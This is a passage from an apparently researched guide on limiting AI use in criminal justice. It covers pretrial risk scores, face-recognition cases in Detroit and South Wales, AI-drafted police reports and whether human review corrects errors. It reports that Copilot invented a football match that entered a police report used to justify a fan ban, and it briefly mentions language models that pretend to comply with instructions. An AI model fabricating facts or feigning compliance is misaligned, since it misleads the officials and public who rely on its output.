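6. Does it systematically undermine human dignity, for example by publicly shaming people?

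The county's score passes as long as defendants can see and correct the answers behind it. California's CSRA is a harder case, because a prisoner who disputes a score has to take it to a different agency.

Even after a "yes", the agency may go ahead if it can redesign the tool, add procedural safeguards, install technical controls or use the tool differently. This is sensible when the fault can be fixed, for example by adding a missing appeal process. But the framework is inconsistent about how much mitigation is enough, requiring the agency to mitigate the risk "adequately" in one place and "fully" in another. The agency's own assessment team decides whether the mitigation is sufficient, and its members may already want the tool.

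The first question is also weakly worded, because a tool passes if substantial human review is possible, even if nobody does it. A detention tool whose recommendations judges always accept would pass because the judges could have disagreed. An agency can close both gaps by deciding in advance which "yes" answers rule out a tool regardless of safeguards, and by having someone outside the project make decisions about mitigation.

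### Classify the risk and the benefit

For tools that survive the screen, the framework has eight questions about risk, and a "yes" to any of them makes the risk "substantial". They cover:

- influence on decisions from stop and search through to parole
- effects on legal rights
- surveillance
- sensitive personal data
- unjustified unequal effects on different groups
- access to programmes, services or due process
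- errors that could lead to wrongful detention
- limits on a person's ability to contest a decision.

The test deliberately leans towards caution. On a scale of 1 to 10, the Council on Criminal Justice would start "substantial" at about 4. Almost any tool that handles a case file processes sensitive data, so a search function for case notes and a score used in detention decisions both count as substantial risks. Agencies that use the test are unlikely to miss a dangerous tool, but the label won't help them decide which of their substantial-risk tools needs the most attention.

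Under the framework, agencies should also compare each tool with current practice, since a high-stakes decision does not automatically become riskier when AI informs it. The comparison is fair, but an agency could use it to justify a lower risk rating. For example, a county could argue that the risk is low because the tool's scores are more consistent than its judges' decisions. It would be safer to base the risk rating on the eight questions alone and use the comparison only to judge the benefit.

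An agency judges the benefit, which the framework calls "opportunity", by how far the tool improves on the existing process, how good the evidence is, whether users and affected communities support it, and what it costs. Savings for the agency count for less if the people the tool scores bear the consequences of its errors. The two ratings together give one of four results.

| | Substantial benefit | Low benefit |
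|---|---|---|
| Substantial risk | Careful implementation: enhanced safeguards and written approval from the head of the agency | Generally avoid: a strong presumption against use |
| Low risk | Standard deployment: basic safeguards | Evaluate: go ahead only if a cost-benefit analysis justifies it |

"Generally avoid" is a presumption that an agency can override. To do so, the agency has to assess the alternatives and explain on the standard form why it is going ahead despite the low benefit. A voluntary framework couldn't stop the agency, but a signed explanation at least gives a court or a journalist something to examine. However, an agency that wants the tool badly enough will find reasons to justify using it.

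The county should classify each use of its score separately. Using the score to justify detention carries a substantial risk. The benefit is low, because about 84 of the 120 people labelled "high" each month would have come to court anyway, and the county has no evidence that judges detain the right people more often when they see the score. This use therefore falls under "generally avoid", and the county decides not to override the presumption against it.

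Using the score to offer help also carries substantial risk, because it involves sensitive data and affects access to a service. Suppose the county runs a six-month trial in which only the staff who make the phone calls see the score. Fewer people miss hearings, the calls cost little, and public defenders support them. The benefit would then be substantial, and this use would qualify for careful implementation. The county also wants judges to see the score when they set conditions of release. The trial did not test that use, so the score should carry very little weight in court.

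### Whether to keep AI out of liberty decisions altogether

Adler, Antoine and Varshney give stricter advice in *A Line in the Sand*, published by the Center for Justice Innovation, a justice reform organisation in New York. They call for a moratorium on any use of AI in criminal justice that would affect people's liberty or pose a substantial risk of harm, to allow time to assess whether AI belongs in such decisions at all. Meanwhile, they advise agencies to begin with the lowest-risk settings and decision points. They also advise against using AI inside police lockups, jails and prisons, or at least limiting it there to work such as speeding up intake and planning for release.

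In pretrial work, the moratorium would rule out using AI to choose between detention and release. Agencies could still use AI to summarise case notes, match people with housing and services, or suggest which clients need help most urgently. These ideas came from a December 2024 working session with technology companies and justice organisations. Jesse Rothman, who later produced the Council on Criminal Justice framework, took part.

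The two organisations disagree about whether to allow a detention tool that might outperform judges. The framework lets an agency use such a tool with enough evidence and safeguards, on the argument that refusing it also harms people, because judges wrongly detain some people without it. Adler and colleagues would keep the tool out of court during the assessment, and they leave open whether it should stay out permanently. They concede that it could be hard to win support for even a temporary pause.

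Much of their evidence concerns language models that invent facts or pretend to comply with instructions, which has little bearing on a table that adds up points for missed court dates. They also call pretrial risk scores an "earlier technology", so it is unclear whether the moratorium would cover the county's score. Some of the uses they consider safer also carry risks, because software that picks out urgent clients makes predictions about people, and an error in a summary of case notes can reach a judge.

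Their advice to start with low-stakes uses is still sound. For example, the county's six-month trial let it find out whether staff keep to a limit while a mistake usually led only to an unnecessary phone call.

### How a written policy can fail to limit anything

South Wales Police had several documents about its live face recognition but still lost *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* in the Court of Appeal in 2020. The software compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges had challenged the force's use of it on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and outside an arena in March 2018. The court found that the policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.

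One document allowed the force to list people wanted on suspicion of an offence, people wanted on a warrant, vulnerable people, and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges accepted the first three categories as objective. The last could cover anyone of interest to the police, so the other three no longer limited who could be listed. A later document left that category out, so officers had two official versions to choose from.

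The force's operating procedure capped the watchlist at 2,000 images, set a maximum rate of false alerts, and said that children would not ordinarily appear, but it didn't settle who could go on the list. On location, the force could point only to a statement that it had used the cameras at all types of event, from large concerts and sports matches to indoor arenas. The judges objected that this described past practice and didn't require anything of anyone. As an example of a real limit, they suggested that the force could use the cameras only where it had reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist would be present.

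The lower court had found that neither use led to a wrongful arrest. The force still lost because the law required proper limits on officers' discretion, whether or not they had misused it. Tomlinson (2020), in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales*, adds that the force had failed to carry out a proper data protection assessment or meet its legal duty to consider equality.

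### How Detroit's limits came to be enforceable

Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit did involve serious harm. A shoplifter stole watches from a Shinola store in 2018, and police sent a blurry still from the store's video to the Michigan State Police for a face search. The search returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams, who was not the thief. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, detectives showed a photo lineup that included him to a security contractor who had not been at the store and had only watched the same video. A detective obtained a warrant without telling the magistrate about these weaknesses. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours.

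The ACLU represented Williams, so this is one side's account. Detroit's police department settled without admitting liability, but its statement in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) confirms that officers at the time had only general policies on technology, identification and arrests. Police commonly treat a face match as a lead, and here they followed it up with a lineup. The lineup added no new evidence, because the contractor compared Williams's photograph with the same poor footage that had produced the match.

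After the arrest, the department wrote a policy on face recognition, with three independent sign-offs. In February 2023 it arrested another innocent person, Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, and held her for 11 hours on suspicion of robbery and carjacking. The department blamed the way police had handled the photo lineup after the match, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. If the department was right, the problem was again how detectives used the match.

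The city settled with Williams in June 2024 for $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The new rules, which are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), would have interrupted the Williams case at almost every step.

| What happened to Williams | Rule under the settlement |
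|---|---|
| Police searched for a shoplifter | Officers may search only for suspects in robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion |
| The image was blurry | Examiners must reject an unsuitable image |
| A computer match became a lead | Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on the lead |
| A man who had seen only the video viewed the lineup | Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view a lineup, and a supervisor must first confirm independent evidence against the suspect |
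| The detective left the weaknesses out of the warrant request | The request must include a report showing the original image, any editing and any flaws |
| The match and the lineup led to the arrest | An arrest needs further independent, reliable evidence and written approval from two commanders |

The rules also bar face searches on mobile devices, to check immigration status, and on live or recorded video, so officers may use only still images. These rules are harder to ignore than most police policies. The remedy for a violation is dismissal, and the department must send its oversight board weekly figures on searches, the crimes involved, the leads produced and any confirmed violations. It also agreed to audit arrests since 2017 that followed a face match and to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence.

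For four years, until June 2028, the city may not weaken the protections, and Williams's side can ask the court to enforce them. After that, the city may propose weaker rules, but any change will still need the oversight board's approval.

The logging rule also has a gap. The department must keep its record of searches for at least one year, but Williams sued 15 months after his arrest. When police deny using face recognition, a complete log is the easiest way to check. In a lawsuit over a 2024 arrest, a woman's lawyer alleges that Detroit officers did no investigation, while police told Michigan Public (2025) that they had not used face recognition.

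### Write the boundary

Detroit and South Wales suggest a test for each line of a draft. A limit is enforceable if an outsider could tell when someone has broken it, somebody other than the user is in a position to notice, and a breach has consequences. "Staff should use the score responsibly" fails this test because nobody can say what would break it. "Judges must not rely solely on the score" is also weak, because a judge can satisfy it by adding a few words about the seriousness of the charge. Detroit addressed this problem by requiring evidence that does not depend on the face match, and the county can do something similar with written reasons.

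The county's finished boundary fits on a page.

| Item | Limit |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To estimate who may miss court, so that the service can offer phone calls and transport and the judge can choose conditions of release. |
| Permitted users | Only trained pretrial officers may produce a score. Staff who arrange help may see it. The judge and both sides' lawyers may see it together with the answers behind it. |
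| Permitted data | Missed court dates, age and other pending charges. |
| Barred data | Everything else, including race, address, health, immigration status, social media and face-match results. |
| Weight in the decision | The judge may consider the score only when choosing conditions of release. Written reasons must support each condition with facts about the person that would be sufficient without the score. |
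| Barred uses | Detention, bail amounts, charging, plea offers, sentencing, revoking release and police investigations. |
| Breaches | Anyone who misuses a score loses access while the director investigates. The service tells the defence within two working days and asks the judge to reconsider any affected order. |
| Suspension | The system owner suspends the score the same day if (a) anyone changes the questions, points or cut-off without approval; (b) over a quarter, the share of released "high" people who miss court differs by more than five percentage points from the figure on the judge's screen; (c) a monthly check of 40 orders finds more than two without the required reasons; or (d) a court detains someone because of a score. |
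| Changes | The service director and the presiding judge must both approve any change. The county gives 30 days' public notice before it relaxes a limit. |

The data rule lists what officers may use and bars everything else, because no one could list in advance all the data a vendor might add. The rule can't keep out every error. For example, a false face match may still enter the score as a pending charge, which is one reason the defence needs to see the answers and not just the total.

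The purpose also determines which cut-off is acceptable. When the label leads to a phone call, a false positive wastes a little staff time. If it led to detention, the county would jail about 84 people a month who would have attended their hearings. The county keeps the cut-off at two points for offering help because a higher one would deny calls to some people who need them. It has to choose the cut-off again before using the score for anything harsher.

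A judge's reasons meet the weight rule if they still make sense without the score. "High risk, so weekly check-ins" fails because the score is the only reason given. The judge could instead write, "He missed two hearings because he had no transport, so the service will drive him." The missed hearings also feed the score, but the judge may mention them because they are facts about this defendant that his lawyer can dispute or explain.

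Suspension condition (b) is meant to catch drift, such as the change that text reminders could cause. The service labels about 360 people "high" in a quarter. If judges released all of them and the true rate stayed at 30%, chance alone would trigger a suspension in about one of every 30 quarters, so false alarms should be uncommon. The rate may also fall because the phone calls work. Nothing would have gone wrong in that case, but the screen would still need a new percentage before judges used the score again.

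### Approve the boundary and publish it

The Council on Criminal Justice recommends that the head of the agency approve the classification of any substantial-risk tool before buying begins. In the county, the presiding judge also has to adopt the rules on reasons and on barred uses in court, because the head of a pretrial service controls the service's own staff but can't tell judges how to weigh evidence. Prosecutors work for another agency, so the service can refuse to give them scores without a written agreement that rules out use in charging and plea offers, and can stop supplying scores if they break it. Detroit's police use the same method with outside agencies that request face searches.

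The people who approve the limits on a tool's use should not be the ones who proposed the tool, and they should see why other options were rejected as well as the final text. The framework recommends treating the classification memo as a public record, with confidential details protected. Publication can also matter legally, because the Court of Appeal accepted in Bridges that a police force's local policies can count as "law" for human rights purposes, provided the force publishes them.

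The county posts its written limits on AI use on the court's website and gives a copy to everyone it scores. Defence lawyers have the strongest reason to read them, and those who do can object the first time a prosecutor cites a score to argue for detention.

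## Set rules for chatbots and AI-drafted reports

The county's pretrial service now has written limits for its score, but some of its officers also use a chatbot to tidy their interview notes. They started using it through a website, without anyone at the county selecting it, so none of the checks on the score applied to it.

The Council on Criminal Justice points out that staff often adopt general-purpose tools informally, with no oversight from the IT department and no contract to protect the agency. Case details may pass through outside servers. Providers update their models frequently, so a chatbot that worked well in spring may behave differently in autumn under the same name. Because one tool can do an open-ended range of tasks, staff can also put it to a new use without making a purchase that would trigger a review. For example, an officer who first uses a chatbot to correct punctuation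 can later ask it whether a defendant seems likely to miss court.

The problem extends to courts and police forces. In England and Wales, Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found that judges and practitioners use AI informally, outside any pilot or design process. Some American police officers write reports with publicly available AI tools, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. The paper adds that about three-quarters of US police agencies have fewer than 25 officers, so they have very few IT staff who might notice this use.

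### How an invented football match reached a public decision

Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. The city council's safety advisory group had to advise on whether visiting fans could attend, and it relied heavily on West Midlands Police. The force first planned for the fans to come, but changed its mind after a video call on 1 October with Dutch commanders, who had dealt with serious disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam a year earlier.

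Two official accounts cover what followed: a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, and a report by members of Parliament, the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). The force's spoken briefing to the group on 7 October was largely accurate. Two days later, the group's chair asked for a clearer rationale for keeping the fans out. A senior commander's reply on 10 October exaggerated Maccabi fans' part in the violence, and the committee found that some of the reply's questionable content came from an AI search. On 16 October the group advised Aston Villa to give the visiting fans no tickets.

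After public criticism, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider the question, this time with a written report from the force. The report said Maccabi's most recent match in Britain was against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. Someone at the force had searched with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and passed on its invented answer.

The invented match became part of the case for keeping the ban, but it could not have caused the ban, which came eight days earlier. Other AI material, however, had already entered the force's advice through the letter of 10 October. The force did not repeat that letter's errors in its spoken briefing on 16 October, but Cooke thought the commanders would have had them in mind when deciding what to recommend.

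The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the committee on 1 December that the match came from "social media scraping", and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he said the force did not use AI and the match had come from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to correct this and apologise, saying he had relied on advice. The committee concluded that he had not misled it intentionally, because nobody had told him about Copilot. However, others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

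Copilot was only part of the failure. Cooke also found confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief. Some material in the written report had bypassed the force's intelligence staff, and the commander in charge of intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The report also gave the number of Dutch officers deployed as 5,000. The figure in the force's own records was about 2,000, and Guildford later called the higher figure a "professional assumption". A ban on Copilot would have prevented the error about the football match but not this one. A rule that someone must open a source for every factual claim could have caught both.

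The affair had forced Guildford out by February, according to *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (Harris, 2026). In August the police conduct watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating Guildford, along with a senior officer and a staff member, for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The watchdog has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

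The force has since suspended Copilot, according to *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. But the committee saw evidence that the original use was unauthorised, so the suspension will work only if the force can tell when staff ignore it.

### From body-camera audio to a signed report

Police departments usually buy report-drafting software officially, but it can introduce the same kind of error. The officer's body-worn camera records an incident, and the software transcribes the speech. A language model, which generates text by predicting likely words, then turns the transcript into a first-person account. Axon's Draft One, the most prominent product, used OpenAI's GPT-4 for this in late 2024, according to StateScoop. The officer corrects the draft, adds what the microphone missed, and signs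 it. Other products start from facts the officer types in or from a spoken interview with the officer, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Suppose the man in the robbery case tells the patrol, "I wasn't in the shop." A passing bus drowns out part of the second word, and the draft reads, "He stated that he was in the shop." If the officer corrects the sentence, the final report shows no trace of the mistake, but if the officer misses it, the signed report contains a false admission. A defence lawyer who reads it can't tell whether the software got the words wrong, the officer misheard them or the officer lied, and each explanation would lead to different questions in court.

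Reading the final report more carefully won't show which parts the officer wrote and which parts AI wrote. Researchers asked 92 senior law enforcement officers to pick out the reports written with AI, and the ACLU described their performance as "no better than a coin flip", according to Davis Vanguard's *ACLU Study Reveals AI Police Reports Undermine Accuracy* (2026). A supervisor who knows each officer's style may do better, but a department shouldn't count on it.

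An officer who files an AI-drafted report has to defend it as a witness. Eric Atstupenas, general counsel to the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, advised police executives to prepare for questions about who wrote a report, whether anyone reviewed it and whether the agency can prove how it was created. He explains in Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* that this matters most when an officer has used force, because courts then ask what the officer perceived, and the software that drafted the report did not perceive the event.

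The same article describes a Chicago immigration enforcement case in which a federal judge, Sara Ellis, questioned agents' credibility after evidence emerged that at least one had used ChatGPT to prepare a use-of-force report. She also found discrepancies between official accounts and video. An appeals court later vacated her preliminary injunction because the dispute had become moot, so the case sets no binding rule about AI reports. But it shows how a defence lawyer might cite an officer's use of a chatbot to attack that officer's evidence.

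A draft may also change what the officer remembers. A Police1 article about the ACLU's concerns notes that information people receive after an event can alter their memory of it. An officer who reads a fluent account before writing anything may later testify from the draft without realising it. A department could reduce this risk by having officers record what they saw, and why they acted, before they open the draft. That would take up some of the time the software is meant to save.

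### Whether drafting saves time

The most informative trial took place in Manchester, New Hampshire, where only some officers had access to Draft One. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer who also sits on the Council on Criminal Justice task force, analysed when officers started and filed their reports. According to Techdirt, he found no improvement in speed. Officers spent significant time removing irrelevant material, fixing inaccuracies and adding important missing facts. Most still believed the software made them faster, so a department that only surveyed its officers would have reached the wrong conclusion.

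Other departments' results vary. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, reported a 67% cut in writing time, while Anchorage's police found no significant saving and decided not to use the product. Both results appear in a vendor's press release, Police1's *AI in Policing*, so they are weaker evidence than Adams's study. The gap might be due to differences in the types of report, officers' typing habits or how carefully officers check their drafts, since those who barely edit will finish quickly. A pilot therefore needs to count the errors left in filed reports as well as the time spent writing and checking them.

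There are arguments for the software besides speed. A police chief told the US Justice Department's COPS Office that the drafts make his department "look more professional", and that anyone can check a disputed description against the video. The ACLU acknowledged that AI improved the writing, but said that longer words made the reports harder to read. The video is a useful check if someone watches it and the camera was pointing the right way, but an officer who rewatches the whole incident for each report will save little time.

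### Prosecutors and lawmakers set conditions

Prosecutors can restrict these tools without buying or banning them, because police need prosecutors to take their cases. The King County prosecutor's office in Washington explained its refusal to accept AI-drafted reports in a memo to local police in late 2024. An "otherwise excellent" report had mentioned an officer who wasn't at the scene, according to Route Fifty's *Slow approach to law enforcement AI could combat errors and bias* (2025). The office warned that such an error would be "devastating for the case".

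Connecticut's chief state's attorney, Patrick Griffin, imposed a statewide moratorium on AI report-writing software so that agencies could test it and write rules for it. The state police and the police chiefs' association supported him. Griffin has "little doubt" that the technology will make police more efficient (Mahony, *Conn. officials pause statewide LE usage of AI report-writing software*), so he wants a delay rather than a permanent ban. The ACLU (2024) argues that police departments should not use the technology at all.

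One department told the COPS Office that, after prosecutors advised caution, it used Draft One only for minor incidents that don't lead to arrests. This limits the immediate harm from an error, but a minor report can matter later. For example, an officer's account of a noisy argument between neighbours may become evidence if one attacks the other a month later. The department would then need to know which of its old reports had started as AI drafts.

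California and Utah have passed laws that require disclosure when police use AI to write reports and that add safeguards for accuracy and oversight, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*. California's law is SB 524. A defence lawyer can learn from the disclosure that software was involved, but needs the first draft to see which words it produced.

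Public defenders in Connecticut proposed a bill that would have required police to label AI-generated reports and keep every draft, and required the responsible officer to sign and attest to every page. Mahony reports that the moratorium made the bill moot. A police department can adopt the same rules without a statute, but it needs to raise them before it buys a product. Most current products don't let defence lawyers compare the AI's draft with the filed report, according to the vendor's press release.

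### The same technology with a different user and purpose

In September 2026 the task force published case studies that apply its framework to hypothetical agencies. One covers police reports drafted from body-camera audio. Another covers public defenders' use of general-purpose AI tools for legal research, document review, drafting motions and preparing cases. The overview, the Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026), explains that the same technology may raise different questions depending on the user, the purpose, the people affected, the data, the legal duties and the capacity for oversight.

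How easily people can catch errors in AI-drafted text depends most on its purpose. A police report is evidence of what an officer saw and heard. If the software invents a gesture that the camera didn't capture, only the officer's memory can correct it. A defence motion argues about the law, and the defender, the prosecutor or the judge can look up every case it cites. Invented citations are still a serious failing, but a careful lawyer can find them all before filing.

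Refusing AI also has different consequences for public defenders and police. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) describes American public defenders as systematically overworked and under-resourced. If a defender has no time to watch 30 hours of footage, a tool that searches it for mentions of a knife could help the client. The defender should then watch those passages rather than rely on a summary, and remember that the tool may have missed others. Police departments have a weaker case for accepting the risk if, as in Manchester, drafting reports with AI saves no time.

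Defenders also have to protect what clients tell them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully* describes interviews with public defenders who worried about confidentiality and invented content but welcomed help with reviewing evidence and finding old briefs. New Jersey's public defender worked with Princeton University to build a tool for finding briefs. *Princeton's CITP and the NJ Office of the Public Defender* (Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes the tool as searching a closed library of the office's own briefs, internal documents and public directives. It returns existing documents, so the lawyer starts from something a colleague wrote.

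Jennifer Sellitti, who runs the office, says that searches which once took hours now take seconds and that her lawyers verify all the results. This is her own assessment, whereas Manchester ran a trial. The Princeton team also found that off-the-shelf AI doesn't always work well for this kind of search, so other offices have reason to test a general chatbot before assuming it will do the same job.

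### Write an acceptable-use policy

The Council on Criminal Justice's *General-Purpose AI Tools in Criminal Justice Settings* (2026) advises every agency to write a policy for these tools that covers permitted and prohibited tasks, data, review and disclosure, records, and training. The policy should apply even to tools the agency didn't buy, because an employee who pastes AI text into a court filing without proper review has "effectively delegated a professional judgment to a machine".

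The task force advises against entering personal or case-specific details into an outside system unless the agency has formally reviewed how the provider handles data. This affects the county's pretrial service immediately, because its officers paste interview notes into a public chatbot, and the notes consist almost entirely of such details. The county has to stop this practice, so it reviews one provider, opens official accounts that record every prompt, and allows the notes only in those accounts. For each rule, it also decides how someone would notice a breach.

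| Part | The county's rule | How someone would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | Officers may use the chatbot to correct the grammar and layout of their own notes and to draft routine letters to other agencies. They may not ask it for risk estimates, advice on release or summaries of evidence. | The system owner reads 50 randomly chosen prompts a month. |
| Barred data | Sealed records and informants' details may not go into any chatbot. Other case information may go only into the official accounts. | The monthly prompt check covers the official accounts. County computers alert the system owner when someone opens another chatbot. |
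| Review | The officer compares the tidied note with the rough one, line by line, before filing it. | A supervisor repeats the comparison for 40 notes a month. |
| Disclosure | Each note names the tool, what it did and who checked the result. | The system owner compares the accounts' usage log with the filed notes. |
| Records | The case file keeps the rough note, the chatbot's version and the final note. | The supervisor looks for all three versions in the monthly sample, and the defence can ask for them. |
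| Training | Officers receive an account only after training on invented facts, bias and their professional duties. | The system owner compares the list of active accounts with the training register. |

The disclosure rule depends on the usage log because people can't reliably recognise AI text by reading it, as the 92 senior officers found. Keeping the rough note lets anyone see what the chatbot changed. It serves the same purpose as keeping a police report's first draft, except that here the officer writes before the software does.

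The supervisor's sample will reveal common errors sooner than rare ones. If officers use the chatbot for all 400 notes in a month and it alters a fact in 20 of them, a random sample of 40 notes has almost a nine in ten chance of including at least one altered note. If it alters a fact in only four notes, the chance falls to about one in three. The county would then probably need several months to find its first error, but would have about a 92% chance of finding one within six months. These figures assume that the supervisor spots every altered fact in the sample.

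None of these checks covers an officer who uses a chatbot on a personal phone and retypes the answer. The county can make this less tempting by keeping the official accounts easy to use. It also tells officers they won't be punished the first time they report their own unapproved use, provided they do so before anyone relies on the text. An officer who fears dismissal has a strong reason to stay quiet, and the service would learn of the problem only when a defendant disputed the note.

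The county also requires whoever signs a document going to the judge to ask everyone who contributed whether they used AI, record the answers, and open a source for any fact that came from a chatbot. At West Midlands Police, the people who knew about Copilot had not told the chief constable by the time he testified, even though the committee had asked him about AI five weeks earlier.

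## Check whether human review corrects the tool's errors

The county expects its judge to recognize when a "high" label is misleading and its supervisors to notice when the chatbot has altered a note. Most AI policies similarly rely on reviewers to correct a tool's errors. But reviewers can also overrule a tool when it is right, so an agency has to count good and bad overrides before it can say that review helps.

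### Count the errors that reviewers add

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. Reviewers catch 40 of the errors, but they also override 45 of the 900 correct recommendations. The final decisions contain 105 errors, 60 that reviewers missed and 45 that they introduced. That is five more than if the agency had followed every recommendation without review.

The review might still look successful. A manager who asked staff for mistakes they had caught would receive 40 examples. A manager who counted overrides would find 85, and might conclude that staff were thinking for themselves. To find out whether review works, the agency has to measure both the catch rate (here 40%) and the wrongful override rate (45 of 900, or 5%). Review reduces the number of errors only if:

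catch rate × tool's error rate > wrongful override rate × (1 − tool's error rate)

If a tool errs in 10% of cases and reviewers catch 40% of its errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers wrongly override fewer than about 4.4% of the tool's correct outputs. Staying below that limit gets harder as the tool improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to override by mistake. The table applies the same catch rate and wrongful override rate to three tools.

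| Tool's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors caught | Errors introduced | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 120 | 35 | 215 |
| 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 40 | 16 | 48 | 72 |

Reviewers might trust a better tool more and override it less, so an agency that upgrades its software should measure both rates again.

### The case against relying on human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when a tool produces a particular prediction, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a recommendation to release someone. He sorts the policies by what they require of that person.

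| What the policy requires | Policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits or safeguards on decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | Any nominal human involvement avoids the rule. |
| Human discretion over the decision | 14 | People are bad at judging when to depart from a tool. |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | No policy defines it, and its usual ingredients don't reliably improve decisions. |

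Some reviewers trust tools too much. Green cites a 2020 study of live face recognition in London, in which police judged the software's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Other research he cites found that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check, and that explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Bail judges tend to err in the other direction, often overruling recommendations to release people.

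Green also argues that requiring oversight can make a bad tool look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can't improve sentences unless it changes some of them, and if it isn't allowed to change any, there is no reason to use it.

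His argument about the policies is stronger than some of his evidence about people. Several of the experiments he cites tested laypeople, or judges and students making simulated decisions. He also mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of its errors. When he calls judges' overrides "detrimental", he partly means that they raised detention rates. Many people would object to higher detention rates, but the increase doesn't show how many individual decisions were wrong.

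As an alternative, Green would make agencies produce evidence before they rely on oversight. An agency would first rule out uses that are unacceptable no matter how accurate the tool is, then ask how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the tool is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little judgement and the tool is trustworthy, agencies can leave most of it to the tool. In mixed cases, people should decide without the tool unless rigorous research shows that it helps them.

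That research would include laboratory experiments, first with laypeople and then with the officials who would use the tool. The agency would publish its justification and could not use the tool until the public or a democratically accountable body approved. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

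The Council on Criminal Justice framework also calls for a written justification, but lets the agency's head approve it. Green's process would be harder to manipulate, but it would stop many small agencies from using these tools because they cannot run experiments on their own staff. They could rely on evidence from elsewhere, but field studies of judges have produced such different results that doing so is risky.

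### How judges in Kentucky responded to scores

The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson. The increase was larger for people whom the tool rated low or moderate risk. But by the start of 2016, more than half the gain had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges "were going back to their prior ways". A county that checked its judges' decisions only in the first few months would have missed the decline.

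Tools usually give judges a prediction and a recommendation at the same time, so it is hard to tell which one changes their decisions. Alex Albright, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, separated the two by studying Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013. Judges there already had predictions when the state introduced recommendations, so Albright could see the effect of changing the recommendation alone. The Minneapolis Fed reports that in marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%.

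The recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant. Albright suggests that it may have reduced the blame they would face for mistakes. If someone commits a crime after release, the judge can point out that the official tool recommended release. Responding to the risk of blame has little to do with catching the tool's errors.

Fear of blame could also explain why some judges ignore lenient recommendations. *Roadblock to Reform*, from the American Constitution Society, a progressive legal organisation, uses Kentucky to argue that political systems for choosing and retaining judges put pressure on them and obstruct reform. Garrett and Monahan report in *Judging Risk* that a federal judge found local judges in Harris County, Texas, had departed from the pretrial service's release recommendations up to 66% of the time. Their own survey of judges found attitudes to risk assessment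 in sentencing "quite divided".

Overrides can also affect some groups more than others. Green cites Albright's earlier work on Kentucky (2019) and a study of Virginia by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2021) as evidence that judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. An agency therefore needs to measure the catch rate and the wrongful override rate separately for each group, because an average could hide reviewers who correct errors for white defendants and add them for Black defendants.

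### The same tool in Wisconsin and Utah

Randomised trials give stronger evidence, because chance determines which cases come with a score. Researchers ran two such trials of the Public Safety Assessment. The tool uses a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score their risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. Each jurisdiction then uses its own rules to turn the scores into a recommendation.

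The trial ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In half of the hearings, the court commissioner who decided on bail and the lawyers on both sides could see the tool's assessment. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis, explains that a court employee numbered cases as they arrived, which made their assignment to the two groups essentially random.

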